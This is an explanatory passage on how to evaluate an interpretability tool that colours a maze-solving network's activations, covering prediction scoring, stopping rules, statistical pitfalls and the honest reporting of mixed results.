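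Safe predictions, such as that walls and paths will have different colours, can easily inflate a raw count of how many hold. To guard against this, a project can show the list to a colleague who knows the network but hasn't seen the colours, and ask how likely each prediction is to hold. If there are ten predictions and the colleague gives each a 30% chance, the colleague expects three to hold. If six do, the exploration probably found something, because six or more would hold only about 5% of the time if the colleague's estimates were right and the predictions were independent. If the colleague had given each a 60% chance, six would be the expected number and wouldn't suggest that the exploration had found anything.

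The tool also needs a baseline. Someone else could spend the same number of hours with the grey printouts and write their own list of predictions. If five predictions survive from each list, looking carefully was productive, but ndisp may not have helped. Some of the survivors may also hold for untrained networks, as the four groups of corners might, so each needs to be tested on untrained networks before anyone describes it as learned.

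### When to stop

People can be bad at judging when they have run out of things to find, as some of the biologists in Saraiya and colleagues' study were. A stopping rule that Trim sets in advance would be more reliable. For example, he could stop exploring after 40 hours, or earlier if 20 pictures in a row lead to no new specific prediction.

He could also decide in advance when to give up on the current version of the tool, for example if at most one of its first ten predictions turns out to be true. If half of ndisp's predictions are true in the long run, this rule would wrongly discard it only about 1% of the time. If only a tenth are true, the rule would discard it about 74% of the time. Those are good odds for only ten predictions, though the rule would be fairer if it counted only predictions that weren't obvious.

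The tests with viewers need a different kind of stopping rule, because people are tempted to add a few more viewers when a result is close to significant. If someone checks for significance at the 5% level after each quarter of the answers and stops as soon as the result passes, the false-alarm rate is about 13%. Trim should fix the number of viewers beforehand. If a result just misses significance and he wants to continue, he can run a second test with new viewers and report both tests.

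### Reporting a mixed result

Most projects that follow such a plan will pass some tests and fail others. Suppose the viewers pick the real picture out of the lineup and agree on the colours with a kappa of 0.68. In the prediction test, the group with colours gets four more answers right out of 80. The ndisp users finish first, second and fifth.

The results don't establish that ndisp reveals how the network chooses its route or that it helps researchers work faster. The lineup showed that the colouring depends on training, but not how the network chooses. Four extra answers are a gain of 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −10 to +20, so the colours could have helped a fair amount, done nothing or done some harm. Finishing orders at least as favourable to ndisp as first, second and fifth would occur by chance 20% of the time.

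It would be just as wrong to write that the colours don't help people predict the mouse's moves, because the interval includes worthwhile benefits. An accurate summary would be that training affects the colours and viewers largely agree on what they mean, but the study was too small to show whether the colours help anyone predict the network or work faster.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends saying whether each claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. Here the supported claims are descriptive and the predictive one is unresolved. Trim would have no causal claim, because nobody changed the activations in the first three tests and the fourth measured only how quickly people found channels to switch off. He should also list the alternatives that the lineup did not rule out, such as the possibility that any network trained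 on mazes, with or without cheese, would produce similar colours.

The write-up should include the predictions that failed, the number of pictures the researcher looked at and any departures from the plan. Only 20% of the papers that Benito-Santos and colleagues surveyed discussed difficulties with their own evaluation. Those papers had a median quality score of 3, compared with 1 for the rest. This is probably because careful researchers both do better studies and admit problems, rather than because admitting problems improves a study. Still, the scores suggest that readers have little reason to mark down a paper for being candid.

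A test will sometimes turn up a pattern that nobody planned to look for. For example, the viewers with colours might do much better in mazes with long dead ends. That would fit melt fill, but Trim would have noticed it only after dividing the results in one of many possible ways. He should therefore list it as a new prediction to test on the next set of mazes, rather than present it as support.
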